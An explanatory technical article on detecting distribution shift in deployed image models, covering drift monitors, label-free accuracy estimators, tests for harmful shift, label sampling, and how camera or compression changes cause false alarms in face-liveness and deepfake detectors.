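Monitoring an encoder's features can detect many more shifts than monitoring the model's outputs. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) applied ten kinds of change, including blur, noise and rotation, to chest X-rays at three strengths each. They tested windows of 200 images with two classifiers. A monitor of the networks' internal features raised an alarm in 97% of cases, and a monitor of five outputs did so in 52%. Both raised false alarms on only one or two of 30 windows of unaltered images.

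The final step of these classifiers helps explain the gap. It turns 1,024 features, $h$, into outputs

$$z = Wh + b$$

where $W$ is a table of learned weights and $b$ a set of constants. Some changes $\delta$ in the features have no effect because $W\delta = 0$. Badea and colleagues deliberately added changes of this kind. The feature monitor raised an alarm in all six tests, and the output monitor in none, although every output was the same as before. In the ordinary tests with altered images, typically about 87% of the squared change in features was also in directions that did not affect the five outputs.

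Feature monitors are not always more sensitive than output monitors. In an exploratory test with two other networks, the researchers changed the features in ways that altered the outputs. The output monitor detected all four of the larger changes, but the feature monitor detected none of the six changes tested. In another test, the feature monitor also missed changes in directions it had discarded when reducing the data. Both kinds of monitor are useful, but an alarm from either does not prove that the model has become less accurate.

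### Aerial images in windows of 16 to 64

Almansour and Tonguz (2026) used much smaller windows in a more recent comparison, *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*. They tested detectors from two free software libraries, Alibi-Detect and NannyML, on aerial photographs. They trained models on one collection and applied them to two others with matching classes. The accuracy of ResNet-18, a small network, fell from 98.2% to 84.4% on one of these and from 97.5% to 88.2% on the other.

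| Detector, ResNet-18 on the first new collection | 16 images | 32 and 64 images |
|---|---|---|
| Alibi-Detect, Cramér–von Mises | Consistently high detection rate | Consistently high detection rate |
| NannyML, Hellinger distance | Low detection rate | Rate rose with window size |

The Cramér–von Mises test is similar to the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test but uses all the gaps between the two distributions, not only the largest. The Hellinger distance compares their overall shapes. Detection generally improved with larger windows, but the results varied between models and collections, so they don't establish a single best test.

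The high rates are harder to interpret because Almansour and Tonguz report no false-alarm rates for the windows, and a detector that raised an alarm every time would score 100%. The change was also large, since the collections differ in geography, equipment and other ways. Detecting a gradual loss of sharpness in one camera would probably require many more images.

### Scoring each image separately

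Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection scores each image separately, so it doesn't have to wait for a window of images to accumulate. This suits a search-and-rescue drone, which may have to react within a fraction of a second. Some methods use the model's confidence, while others measure how far an image's features are from those of typical training images.

In tests by Almansour and Tonguz, six out-of-distribution (OOD) detection methods separated images of the original and new collections only moderately well, with AUCs between 0.71 and 0.77. A threshold that classified 95% of one group correctly misclassified 83% to 88% of the other, so an operator could not use it to decide which individual images to trust.

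Window tests can succeed with the same weak signal because they combine many images. If the scores in both collections were normally distributed with equal spread, an AUC of 0.77 would mean that their averages differ by about one standard deviation. Single scores would overlap heavily, but the average of 16 scores varies only a quarter as much as a single score, so the same difference would be about four times the standard deviation of that average.

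When problems are rare, per-image OOD scores work better than window tests. One badly damaged image among 1,000 barely affects a window test but may have an extreme OOD score. OOD scores can still miss bad exposure, as they did in the ImageNet-ES experiments.

### Checking the camera directly

If the likely faults are known, a monitor can look for them without comparing samples. Aher (2026), in *Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis*, presents a network for driver-assistance cameras. It estimates the severity of twelve problems, including fog, glare, motion blur and a blocked lens, from a single image. The severities, $s_i$, run from 0 to 1 and combine into a health score:

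$$H = \prod_{i=1}^{12}(1-s_i)^{a_i}$$

The exponent $a_i$ is larger for more dangerous problems. It is 1.84 for a blocked lens and 0.76 for compression. If a lens blockage of severity 0.3 is the only problem, the score is $0.7^{1.84} \approx 0.52$, which counts as critical. Compression of the same severity gives $0.7^{0.76} \approx 0.76$, which counts only as degraded. An average over all twelve problems would make a single serious problem look minor.

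Aher applied twelve types of degradation to road images in steps and ran YOLOv8, a common object detector, on them. The detector counted as failing when it lost 20% of its original score, and a monitor warned when its health score fell below 0.8. Seven of the twelve types caused a failure, and the monitor warned before each one, on average 0.47 severity units earlier. An out-of-distribution (OOD) method warned 0.19 units earlier. The detector's own confidence and three standard measures of image quality gave no early warning.

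However, the monitor also gave warnings for the five problems that never caused a failure. Some warnings may also come too early to be useful. For compression, the lead was 0.9 on a severity scale from 0 to 1, so the warning came at a severity of 0.1 or less. Because the lead is measured in severity rather than seconds, it does not show how long a driver has to react. Fog may thicken over an hour, but mud can block a lens almost instantly.

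The network learned from artificially damaged images. On real images of fog, rain and snow, it identified the weather with a balanced accuracy of 84.2% without further training, but its health score could not be checked because those images had no severity measurements. The twelve problems do not include dead pixels, colour failures, misaligned lenses or long-term wear. A camera-health monitor of this kind can also miss drift that does not affect the camera's condition, such as when the car enters a country with unfamiliar vehicles.

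### When only the correct label changes

None of these methods can detect concept shift if the images stay the same, as when a health centre adopts a stricter grading scale. The features and the model's outputs stay the same too, so a larger window doesn't help.

Labels can reveal the change only after they arrive. *What Changed?* (2026) tested a method that monitors both the inputs and their relation to the labels. When labels arrived without delay, the method detected a change in that relation after 1,300 samples. It took 2,300 samples when labels arrived 1,000 samples late, and 3,300 when they arrived 2,000 late. The delay did not affect how quickly it detected changes in the inputs. A hospital that gets its labels a year late could therefore use the wrong grading scale for a year before a monitor detected the change, unless someone at the health centre mentioned it.

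## Can accuracy be estimated before the labels arrive?

An alarm from a drift monitor means the images have changed. To decide whether to keep using the model, the operator needs to know how many of its new answers are wrong, but the true labels may take months to arrive. Several methods try to estimate accuracy sooner, using the new images with either the model's confidence or a second model. Some estimates come within a few percentage points of the true accuracy on standard benchmarks, but each method relies on an assumption that nobody can check without labels.

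### Reading accuracy from confidence

The simplest way to estimate accuracy without labels is to average the model's confidence over the new images. A classifier gives every class a probability, and its confidence is the probability of the class it chooses. If the model is calibrated, it is right on 80% of the images for which its confidence is 80%, so its average confidence equals its accuracy.

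Many networks are overconfident even on familiar images. The "difference of confidence" method allows for this by taking the accuracy on labelled validation images and subtracting the drop in average confidence between those images and the new, unlabelled ones.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, propose a third method, average thresholded confidence:

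1. Measure the error rate on labelled validation images. Suppose it is 10%.
2. Find the confidence level that 10% of those images fall below. Suppose it is 0.62.
3. Count how many new images fall below 0.62. If 18% do, the estimated accuracy is 82%.

The three methods can give quite different estimates of accuracy for the same model. Suppose the model's average confidence was 94% on the validation images and is 89% now.

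| Method | Calculation | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 89% | 89% |
| Difference of confidence | 90% − (94% − 89%) | 85% |
| Thresholded confidence | 100% − 18% | 82% |

The 18% of images below the threshold are not necessarily the ones the model gets wrong. For any threshold,

$$\text{error} = \text{share below} - \text{right but below} + \text{wrong but above}$$

Step 2 picks the threshold at which the last two terms cancel on the validation images. The estimate is correct in deployment only if they still cancel. Suppose that 8% of the new images are classified correctly but score below 0.62, while 14% are classified incorrectly but score above it. The true error rate is then 18 − 8 + 14 = 24%, so the model's accuracy is 76% rather than the estimated 82%.

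### Asking a second model

In *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) train two copies of a network on the same images, changing only random details such as the starting weights, and count how often the copies disagree on unlabelled images. The disagreement rate was close to the error rate of a single copy. This is surprising, because two copies that each have an error rate of 10% could disagree on anywhere from 0% to 20% of images.

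Jiang and colleagues prove that the two rates are equal, on average over training runs, if the ensemble of all possible runs is calibrated. The two-class case shows why. Take a group of images on which a share $q$ of the runs would answer "cat" and the rest "dog". Two random runs disagree with probability $2q(1-q)$. If the ensemble is calibrated, a share $q$ of these images really are cats, so one random run is wrong with probability

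$$q(1-q) + (1-q)q = 2q(1-q)$$

With $q = 80\%$, the disagreement rate and the error rate are both 32%. But suppose a new camera makes some dogs look like cats, and only 60% of the images in this group are cats. The runs still disagree 32% of the time, but the error rate rises to $0.8 \times 0.4 + 0.2 \times 0.6 = 44\%$.

On ordinary test images from three standard collections, the error rate was typically between 1 and 1.3 times the disagreement rate. Jiang and colleagues also trained networks on one of four image styles (photographs, art, cartoons and sketches) and tested them on the others. For networks pretrained on ImageNet, the error and disagreement rates roughly matched, except when networks trained on photographs were tested on cartoons or sketches, and when networks trained on sketches were tested on photographs.

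Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, point out that an ensemble's calibration can get worse as disagreement rises, which is when an operator would want to use the method. They also note that checking the calibration on new data requires labels.

### How far off the estimates were

Garg and colleagues compared these estimators on the same shifts. They first adjusted each model's confidence by temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw scores by a constant chosen on validation images. The table gives the average gap between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points.

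| Shift | Average confidence | Difference of confidence | Disagreement | Thresholded confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, newly collected photographs | 6.89 | 6.07 | 4.77 | 2.85 |
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.02 | 5.76 | 6.23 | 0.80 |
| FMoW satellite images | 12.84 | 4.45 | 5.74 | 2.72 |
| RxRx1 cell images | 4.84 | 5.98 | 6.03 | 4.47 |
| MNIST digits, other collections | 14.81 | 14.56 | 24.42 | 3.50 |
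| Living-17, new kinds of animal | 26.11 | 25.73 | 23.53 | 11.39 |
| Nonliving-26, new kinds of object | 29.87 | 29.31 | 29.56 | 18.26 |

Thresholded confidence has the smallest error in every row. On the satellite images, its estimates differed from the true accuracy by less than three points on average, whereas average confidence without temperature scaling was off by 33.5 points.

The last two rows also include artificial damage such as blur, but the main difficulty is that each class contains kinds of animal or object missing from the training images, just as a model's training images of stoves might include none with a single burner. All the methods did badly on these rows. Corrections learned from earlier shifts help only partly. Garg and colleagues fitted the difference-of-confidence method to labelled examples of shifts in familiar kinds of animal, then applied it to new kinds. Its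 average error fell from 24.4 to 13.3 points, still above the 10.2 points that thresholded confidence achieved without such fitting.

These results are for DenseNet and other small networks of the time. They don't show how well the estimators work on current vision-language models, whose free-text answers may not come with a comparable confidence score.

### Two hospitals with the same images

No estimator can be reliable under every shift. Suppose 10% of the patients in a model's training data are sick. The model flags every X-ray with a certain shadow, which appears in 90% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones. The model classifies 90% of patients correctly, and 18% of the X-rays show the shadow.

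Two hospitals now use the model, and 34% of X-rays at each show the shadow. At one hospital, an outbreak has raised the share of sick patients to 30%. This is label shift, so the shadow is as common as before among sick patients and among healthy ones, and accuracy is still 90%. The other hospital has started inviting people because an earlier scan showed a shadow. This is covariate shift, so a shadow means disease half the time, as it did in the training data. The model is correct for half of the 34% of patients with a shadow and nearly 99% of the rest, so its accuracy is 82%.

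The training data and the new unlabelled images are the same at both hospitals, so any method that uses only these must return the same estimate for both. If it returns 82%, that estimate is eight points too low at the hospital with the outbreak. If doctors have also changed their definition of the disease, the true accuracy could be anything from 0% to 100%.

Garg and colleagues prove that an operator can calculate an arbitrary classifier's accuracy from the training distribution and the new, unlabelled images only if some further assumption determines $p(y|x)$, the probability of each label for a given new image. If only covariate shift or only label shift has occurred, the operator can calculate accuracy by giving more weight to the validation images or classes that have become more common, provided the training data cover them. But the operator has to know which of the two shifts has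 occurred.

The estimators avoid naming a type of shift, but each makes an assumption about how the model behaves on the new images.

| Estimator | What has to be true | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | Average confidence equals accuracy on the new images | The model becomes overconfident |
| Difference of confidence | Accuracy falls as much as average confidence | Confidence barely moves while accuracy drops |
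| Thresholded confidence | Unconfident right answers balance confident wrong ones | Confident errors become more common |
| Disagreement | The ensemble is calibrated on the new images | Both copies make the same mistake |

### When confidence drifts as well

A change of equipment can alter a model's confidence without altering its answers. Suppose sharper images multiply the gap between a model's two class scores by 1.5. An image that had a confidence of 0.58 now has about 0.62, with the same predicted class. Some images therefore cross the threshold, and the estimated accuracy rises although the real accuracy has not changed.

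A model that stays confident as its accuracy falls is more dangerous. *Beyond Accuracy: Assessing Calibration of Geospatial Foundation Models and Their Sensitivity to Distribution Shifts* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 image encoders on four collections of satellite and aerial images. The study left the encoders unchanged, trained a simple classifier on the output of each, and then added artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images at five levels of severity.

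Average accuracy fell from 84% to 34% with cloud at level 3, and to 15% at level 5. Almost every model became overconfident. The researchers measured this by sorting images into 15 groups by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. From clear images to level 3, the average gap grew from 3.4 to 40 points for the eight encoders trained on satellite or aerial images, and from 3.8 to 24 points for seven encoders trained on everyday photographs. Average confidence would therefore have overstated the satellite group's accuracy by up to 40 points on average. Motion blur did much less damage.

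Lehmann and colleagues then tried the usual fixes. Temperature scaling, fitted on 400 clear images per collection, left the 40-point gap almost unchanged at 40.3 points. Averaging five classifiers helped some encoders but left large gaps. A Gaussian process classifier roughly halved the overconfidence under heavy cloud but raised the gap on clear images from about 3.6 to 10.8 points. Picking the best-calibrated encoder in advance wouldn't have worked either, because the encoders' calibration ranking on clear images had almost no relation to their ranking under cloud.

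Setting aside the least confident 10% of images normally raises accuracy on the rest, but this benefit shrank towards zero as the damage grew more severe. The study did not test thresholded confidence or disagreement, but low confidence is a poor guide to the number of errors when the model makes so many of them with high confidence. The clouds were synthetic and the encoders were never fine-tuned, so results could differ with real weather or a fully retrained model.

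### Testing for harm instead of estimating accuracy

An operator may only need to know whether a shift is harmful. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) presents the Detectron, a test that needs no new labels. It trains new networks to classify the original training data correctly while disagreeing with the deployed model on a window of new images. During this training, disagreeing on every new image counts for less than classifying one more training image correctly.

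If the new images resemble the training data, a network can't easily change its answers on them without also making mistakes on the training data. If they are unfamiliar, it can change its answers more easily. The operator runs the same procedure many times on held-out images from the original source to learn how much disagreement is normal. The test raises an alarm if the disagreement on the new window exceeds 95% of those results.

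The table shows how often three methods detected two real shifts at a 5% false-alarm rate. One shift is a newly collected version of the CIFAR-10 photographs, and the other is Camelyon17, the tissue images from different hospitals. The Detectron figures are for a version that measures how uncertain the networks' combined answers are.

| Method | CIFAR-10: 10 images | 20 | 50 | Camelyon17: 10 images | 20 | 50 |
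|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS tests on model outputs | 7% | 5% | 12% | 16% | 38% | 87% |
| MMD with a trained kernel | 24% | 10% | 5% | 42% | 62% | 69% |
| Detectron | 35% | 56% | 92% | 97% | 100% | 100% |

The Detectron can detect a change of hospital from ten images, far fewer than most two-sample tests need. But the models lost accuracy on both shifts, so these results don't show whether it also raises an alarm when a shift is harmless. The method assumes that the labelling rule has not changed, and it requires training several networks for each window. Ginsberg and colleagues warn that an alarm could lead a hospital to reject a model that would have helped its patients.

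Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, test for harm directly, but their method needs true labels for at least some of the new images. It calculates an upper limit $U$ for the original error rate and, as labels arrive, a lower limit $L_t$ for the average error rate since monitoring began. The alarm goes off when

$$L_t > U + \varepsilon$$

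where $\varepsilon$ is the increase that the operator is willing to tolerate. The lower limit remains valid however often the operator checks it, like the betting monitors for drift. In one test on simulated numerical data, 1,000 labelled examples from the original source left a margin of about 2.5 points. With that margin, a measured error rate of 10% and a tolerance of 5 points, the alarm would need a lower limit above 17.5%.

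In an experiment on handwritten digits with a tolerance of 10 points, only moving the digits sideways or up and down was consistently harmful. People would probably consider this the mildest change, since the others included blur and a zigzag line across the digit. The researchers made all the changes in software.

A long record of good performance can delay the alarm. If a model has an error rate of 10% over 10,000 labelled images and the rate then jumps to 30%, the overall error rate reaches 17.5% only after another 6,000 labelled images. As with the betting monitors, the remedy Podkopaev and Ramdas describe is to keep starting new tests.

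### What 384 labels can do

A small random sample of labels avoids most of these assumptions. If a model's accuracy is $p$ and the operator labels $n$ randomly chosen images, the 95% margin of error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

When accuracy is near 90%, 384 labels give a margin of error of plus or minus 3 points, enough to tell 90% from 82%. The number of labels needed is the same whether the system handles ten thousand images a month or ten million. At two minutes per image, labeling would take one person about 13 hours. A margin of 5 points requires 138 labels, and a margin of 1 point requires about 3,460.

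By the same calculation, thresholded confidence's average error of 2.7 points on satellite images is about what 80 random labels would give if the true accuracy were near 90%, or 215 labels if it were near 50%. Avoiding that much labeling is useful if specialists have to do it. But for the new kinds of object, where the average error was 18.3 points, six random labels would have given a smaller average error at any true accuracy.

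Labelling a random sample of images can estimate accuracy under any type of shift, including a change in the labelling rule, as long as the labellers use the current rule. But sampling doesn't make the true labels available any sooner. If a label depends on whether a cancer becomes visible next year, an operator who wants an estimate this week has to rely on an expert's reading, which may be wrong.

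Overall accuracy is also the wrong measure for a rare disease. If 80 in 10,000 women have cancer, a random sample of 384 will contain about three cancers, far too few to estimate sensitivity. Finding 384 cancers would take a random sample of about 48,000 women.

### Combining a few labels with many predictions

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, make a small sample go further. A second model labels a large number of new images, and a few true labels correct its mistakes. In its simplest form, the estimate is

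$$\hat{R} = \text{apparent error}_{\text{unlabelled}} + \left(\text{true error} - \text{apparent error}\right)_{\text{labelled}}$$

where "apparent error" treats the second model's answers as correct.

Suppose the deployed model disagrees with a second model on 12% of 1,000 unlabelled images. On another 100 images with true labels, it is wrong on 17 and disagrees with the second model on 11, so disagreement understates the error rate by 6 percentage points. Adding this correction gives an estimated error rate of 12 + (17 − 11) = 18%. If disagreement incorrectly indicates whether the deployed model is wrong on 8 of the 100 labelled images, the margin of error is about 5.8 points, compared with 7.4 points using the 100 labels alone. Matching that smaller margin without the second model would take about 160 labels.

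A poor second model makes the estimate less precise, but on average the true labels cancel its bias. The second model has to differ from the deployed one. If the deployed model supplies the labels and the operator counts only right and wrong answers, the apparent error is always zero, so those labels add no information.

Zhang and colleagues use these estimates in Podkopaev and Ramdas's test and prove that the limit on false alarms still holds, however good or bad the second model is. They report earlier and more accurate detection than existing methods in experiments that included image classification. According to them, label-free monitors need assumptions about calibration that are hard to verify, and a 2025 method by Schirmer and colleagues needs assumptions about the error rates of the model that supplies the labels. Zhang and colleagues' method avoids these assumptions but needs a few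 true labels in every period.

### When only flagged cases get labels

In many systems, labels arrive only for the cases the model flags. A cancer screening programme sends flagged women for further tests, but women who are not flagged may get no definite answer for years. The operator can therefore calculate what share of flags are correct, but not how many cancers the model misses.

This can make a failing model look better. In the earlier illustrative screening example, a drop in every score raised the number of missed cancers from 7 to 18. It also raised the share of flags that were correct from 13% to 34%, because false flags fell much more sharply than correct ones.

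More labels from flagged cases don't help. Methods that combine true labels with predictions also fail, because the labelled images don't represent the rest. The operator has to label some unflagged cases too, chosen at random with a known probability. If the programme checks one unflagged woman in 20, each missed cancer it finds represents about 20 among all unflagged women.

With rare diseases, even this is imprecise. A check of one in 20 has a 40% chance of finding none of the 18 missed cancers. The programme can improve its chances by checking more of the women whose scores are just below the threshold, where missed cancers are probably more common, and giving each of those cases proportionately less weight. It still has to check some women with very low scores, because any cancers among them would otherwise never appear in the figures.

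## Why can drift look like an attack, and how can the two be told apart?

Services that open accounts online may ask people to photograph their face and identity card. If a phone update changes how those photographs look, fraud-detection software may reject honest people as impostors. An operator who sees a fraud alert starts to doubt the customer, whereas a drift alarm caused by the same update would lead the operator to doubt the camera or the model.

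### How a genuine image gets an attacker's score

Developers can collect plenty of genuine images, but not examples of attacks that nobody has tried yet. Many detectors therefore learn what genuine images looked like in the training data and flag whatever doesn't fit. Working out how likely it is that an image $x$ is an attack takes more than that:

$$\frac{P(\text{attack}|x)}{P(\text{genuine}|x)} = \frac{p(x|\text{attack})}{p(x|\text{genuine})}\times\frac{P(\text{attack})}{P(\text{genuine})}$$

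The first fraction on the right compares how often attackers and genuine users produce an image like $x$, and the second compares how common attacks and genuine uses are. A detector trained only on genuine images can estimate just $p(x|\text{genuine})$, and its estimate is based on the cameras in use when the training images were taken. It assigns low probability to genuine images from a new camera, so its score rises as it would for a fake.

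Vacanti and Van Looveren (2020), in *Adversarial Detection and Correction by Matching Prediction Distributions*, describe a detector for adversarial examples that has this property. It uses an autoencoder, a network that squeezes an image into a few numbers and then rebuilds it. They trained the autoencoder on normal images only, so that a classifier would give the rebuilt image, $x'$, the same class probabilities as the original. A deliberate alteration usually doesn't survive the rebuilding, so the classifier's answers to the two versions differ. If $M_k$ is the classifier's probability for class $k$, the score is

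$$S(x) = \sum_k M_k(x)\ln\frac{M_k(x)}{M_k(x')}$$

Suppose the classifier gives "cat" 90% and "dog" 10% for the original image. If the rebuilt image gets 85% and 15%, the score is about 0.01. If it gets 20% and 80%, the score is about 1.15. The operator can set the alarm threshold using only normal images, for example so that 1% of them exceed it.

On small colour photographs, the detector achieved an AUC of 0.93 in separating normal images from those altered by a strong attack, when the attacker knew the classifier but not the detector. Vacanti and Van Looveren then tested it on photographs with ordinary noise, blur and changes of brightness. The detector's average score was 2.9 to 5.9 times as high when this damage turned the classifier's right answer into a wrong one as when the answer stayed the same.

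They present this as an advantage because the score flags drift that causes errors. It is one, as long as the operator takes the alarm to mean "this answer may be wrong" and not "someone has tampered with this image". The score also doesn't measure how badly an image is damaged. Among the misread images, it fell slightly as the damage became more severe.

Detectors trained on both genuine and fake images can raise false alarms or miss fakes when images drift. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (Singh, Verma and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which detectors classed anything unfamiliar as "real", including fakes from new image generators. Drift can cause false alarms in such a detector if the change happens to resemble something it learned as a sign of forgery, and otherwise it can cause missed fakes.

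### Nine face checks on three phones

Presentation attack detection (PAD) software checks whether a face or document shown to a camera is genuine or a fake, such as a print, a screen or a mask. Its bona fide error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine presentations it wrongly classifies as attacks. *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (Howard, Plesh and colleagues, 2026) reports a US Department of Homeland Security-sponsored test of how this rate changes with the light, the phone and the way people take the picture.

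In September 2024, 634 paid volunteers photographed their own faces with an iPhone 14, a Google Pixel 7 and a Samsung Galaxy S22. The researchers ran the pictures through nine commercial PAD systems, each from a different company. The systems analysed finished photographs and did not require the user to blink or turn their head. All but one were in active use in 2024. Because every volunteer was genuine, any picture flagged as an attack was a false alarm. The companies had set the systems to aim for a false alarm rate (BPCER) of 1%.

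About half the volunteers took pictures in an enclosure under office lighting (600 to 650 lux) and again in near darkness (20 lux or less). A staff member helped them line up their faces and checked each picture. All 634 volunteers also used an app that took the picture automatically, in good light but without help. A system passed if its BPCER stayed below 3% on all three phones.

| PAD system | Office light | Automatic capture | Low light |
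|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 9% | 5% |
| B | 44% | 24% | 31% |
| C | 0% | 0% | 66% |
| D | 0% | 21% | 7% |
| E | 0% | 2% | 25% |
| F | 5% | 39% | 50% |
| G | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| H | 2% | 8% | 6% |
| I | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| Systems that passed | 78% | 44% | 11% |

*BPCER on whichever phone gave the highest rate.*

In low light, system C rejected 66% of genuine users on the iPhone, 38% on the Pixel and 4% on the Galaxy. In office light, its rejection rate rounded to zero on all three phones. A company that tested it only in a bright office, or only on the Galaxy, would have had little warning of these failures. Howard and colleagues estimate that error rates vary almost as much between phones as between vendors.

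Some of the failures were narrow. The low-light test had roughly 317 volunteers, so 3% is about 10 people and 5% is about 16. Systems A and I might have passed with a different group, but chance can't explain rates of 25% to 66%.

The drop from 78% to 44% has several possible causes. With automatic capture there was no one to reject a bad picture, the light was warmer and came more from the front, and Apple's and Google's software cropped the faces differently. The researchers also counted it as an error when a system gave no answer, so some of the rejected users may have had a photograph that the software couldn't process, as happened with eye photographs in the Thai clinics, rather than one that it classified as fake.

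The test did not measure how many attacks each system caught. System G, the only one to pass everywhere, may be very good at recognising genuine faces, or it may raise few alarms of any kind.

### Few attacks among many alarms

Howard and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all the results. Compared with office light, automatic capture doubled the odds of an error and low light quadrupled them. For a typical system, the model predicts a BPCER of 1.4% in office light, 2.8% with automatic capture and 5.4% in low light.

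Even 5.4% may be too high, because attacks are usually rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 sessions are attacks and the system catches 95 of them under all conditions. This catch rate is assumed, not taken from the test.

| Per 100,000 sessions | Office light | Automatic capture | Low light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine users flagged | 1,399 | 2,797 | 5,395 |
| Attacks caught | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| Total alarms | 1,494 | 2,892 | 5,490 |
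| Share of alarms that are attacks | 6.4% | 3.3% | 1.7% |

If a reviewer spends two minutes on each alarm, the total review time grows from about 50 hours to 183, and the reviewer catches no more attackers. Only about one alarm in 58 is a real attack, down from one in 16, so the reviewer could easily start to dismiss every alarm.

An operator who saw only the total would find that alarms had nearly quadrupled. For attacks alone to explain that rise, they would have to increase from 100 to about 4,300. Because there are so many genuine users, a modest change in how the system handles them is often the more likely explanation.

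Large attack campaigns do happen, though. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (Das, Pavan Kumar C and Ramachandra, 2026) describes a platform that sold fake passports and driving licences for about $15 each. Its operator pleaded guilty after selling more than 10,000 documents made with AI. The arithmetic justifies looking for drift early, but it can't rule out a campaign.

### A compression standard that resembles a deepfake

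Compression can also give genuine photographs traces typical of fakes. JPEG AI, an international standard since February 2025, compresses a picture with one neural network and rebuilds it with another. Like many image generators, the second network uses upsampling, which leaves faint, regular patterns that deepfake detectors often look for.

In *Is JPEG AI going to change image forensics?* (2024), Cannas, Mandelli and colleagues tested nine published detectors on genuine and generated pictures before and after compression. The table gives the share of genuine pictures that the detectors classified as fake. An uncompressed colour picture takes 24 bits per pixel, so 0.12 bits per pixel is a 200-fold reduction.

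| Bits per pixel | One of the detectors | Median of all nine | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before JPEG AI | 3% | 4% | 0% and 30% |
| 1.0 | 8% | 8% | 0% and 97% |
| 0.5 | 38% | 38% | 2% and 98% |
| 0.25 | 86% | 65% | 6% and 99% |
| 0.12 | 96% | 72% | 16% and 99% |

Poor picture quality doesn't explain these errors. At 0.5 bits per pixel, the compressed pictures scored 0.99 out of 1 on a standard measure of similarity to the originals, yet half the detectors flagged at least 38% of them.

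The detector in the second column also missed fewer fakes at the strongest setting, 4% instead of 54%, but only because it was classifying nearly every picture as fake. Its accuracy, averaged over genuine and fake pictures, was 50%, no better than chance.

Ordinary JPEG compression mostly had the opposite effect. At a quality setting of 65 out of 100, the same detector raised almost no false alarms but missed 85% of fakes. Another detector normally missed 2% of fakes and flagged 13% of genuine pictures. It classified practically everything as fake after JPEG AI at the strongest setting, and practically everything as genuine after ordinary JPEG. This is probably because ordinary JPEG erases the traces that image generators leave, while JPEG AI adds similar ones. However, one of the nine detectors raised more false alarms and missed fewer fakes after ordinary JPEG at quality 65.

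JPEG AI also degraded the performance of software that marks which parts of a picture have been pasted in or altered. The $F_1$ score of TruFor, a leading program for this task, fell from 0.66 to 0.37 at the strongest setting, compared with 0.58 after ordinary JPEG at quality 65. TruFor missed some altered areas and marked some untouched ones.

Training on the new format helped only partly. Cannas and colleagues retrained one detector after compressing a fifth of its training pictures with JPEG AI. The detector's false-alarm rate fell from 61% to 25% at 0.5 bits per pixel, but only from 96% to 65% at the strongest compression. It also missed slightly more fakes among uncompressed pictures.

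How many false alarms this causes in practice will depend on how widely cameras and websites adopt the format and how strongly they compress images. Cannas and colleagues also conclude, more generally, that once ordinary photographs routinely pass through neural networks, evidence that a network has processed a picture no longer shows that anyone meant to deceive.

### Detectors that learned the file format

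Some detectors never learn to recognise forgery very well because their training data contains an easier clue. In GenImage, a large training set for deepfake detectors, the genuine pictures are JPEGs and the generated ones are PNGs, a format that loses no detail. A detector can score well on such data by checking for traces of JPEG compression.

*Fake or JPEG?* (Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) tested whether detectors were doing this by training a ResNet-50 network on GenImage pictures and giving it genuine portraits that had never been JPEG-compressed.

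| Genuine portraits saved as | Correctly classified as genuine |
|---|---|
| PNG | 80% |
| JPEG, quality 95 | 95% |
| JPEG, quality 80 | 99.95% |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 100% |

All the portraits were genuine, so compression had no generator traces to erase. The detector must have learned to associate JPEG compression with authenticity. If a company using it switched its app from high-quality JPEG to PNG, the false alarm rate would rise from about 5% to 20%, even though the new files are closer to what the camera recorded.

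Image size also misled the detectors. Each generator in GenImage produces pictures of a fixed size, and the detectors made more errors on genuine pictures of about that size. A website that starts shrinking its users' photographs could therefore cause false alarms. When Grommelt and colleagues gave genuine and generated training pictures the same compression and similar sizes, average accuracy across generators rose from 72% to 83%.

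In September 2026 Singh and colleagues reported the same flaw in a set of 2,000 real and generated faces they had used to test their own system. All 250 real files they checked had one JPEG setting and all 250 generated files had another, so a program could tell them apart without examining any pixels. The system was 94.7% accurate on these faces but only 50% accurate on 80 screenshots. Accuracy may have fallen because the system could no longer rely on the JPEG settings, or because the screenshots were too unlike faces. The screenshot test is too small and too different from the first to show which.

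Changes in how software prepares a picture can also affect a detector's results. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?*, tested a method that needs no training of its own. It measures how accurately an existing network can rebuild a picture, because generated pictures tend to rebuild better. When they kept pictures at their original resolution instead of first resizing them to 512 pixels, the AUC for fakes from one generator fell from 0.91 to 0.53, barely better than guessing. For another generator, it rose from 0.83 to 0.99. These figures measure how well the method ranks pictures, not how many false alarms a deployed system would raise.

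A software fault can also look like a forgery. Singh and colleagues' system combines five scores from three detectors. For a picture of a single pixel, four scores were missing and the fifth strongly indicated that the picture was genuine. The system still gave a 99.85% probability that the picture was AI-generated, because its developers had never trained the combining step on missing scores. On Apple computers, a fault in another program made three of the scores disappear without an error message, and one document got a probability of 100% on one run and 2% on another.

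### Identity cards from other countries

A detector may learn to treat an identity card's fixed layout, typeface and background pattern as signs of authenticity. It could then flag a genuine card from another country, or a redesigned version of a familiar one, because the expected pattern is missing or in a different place.

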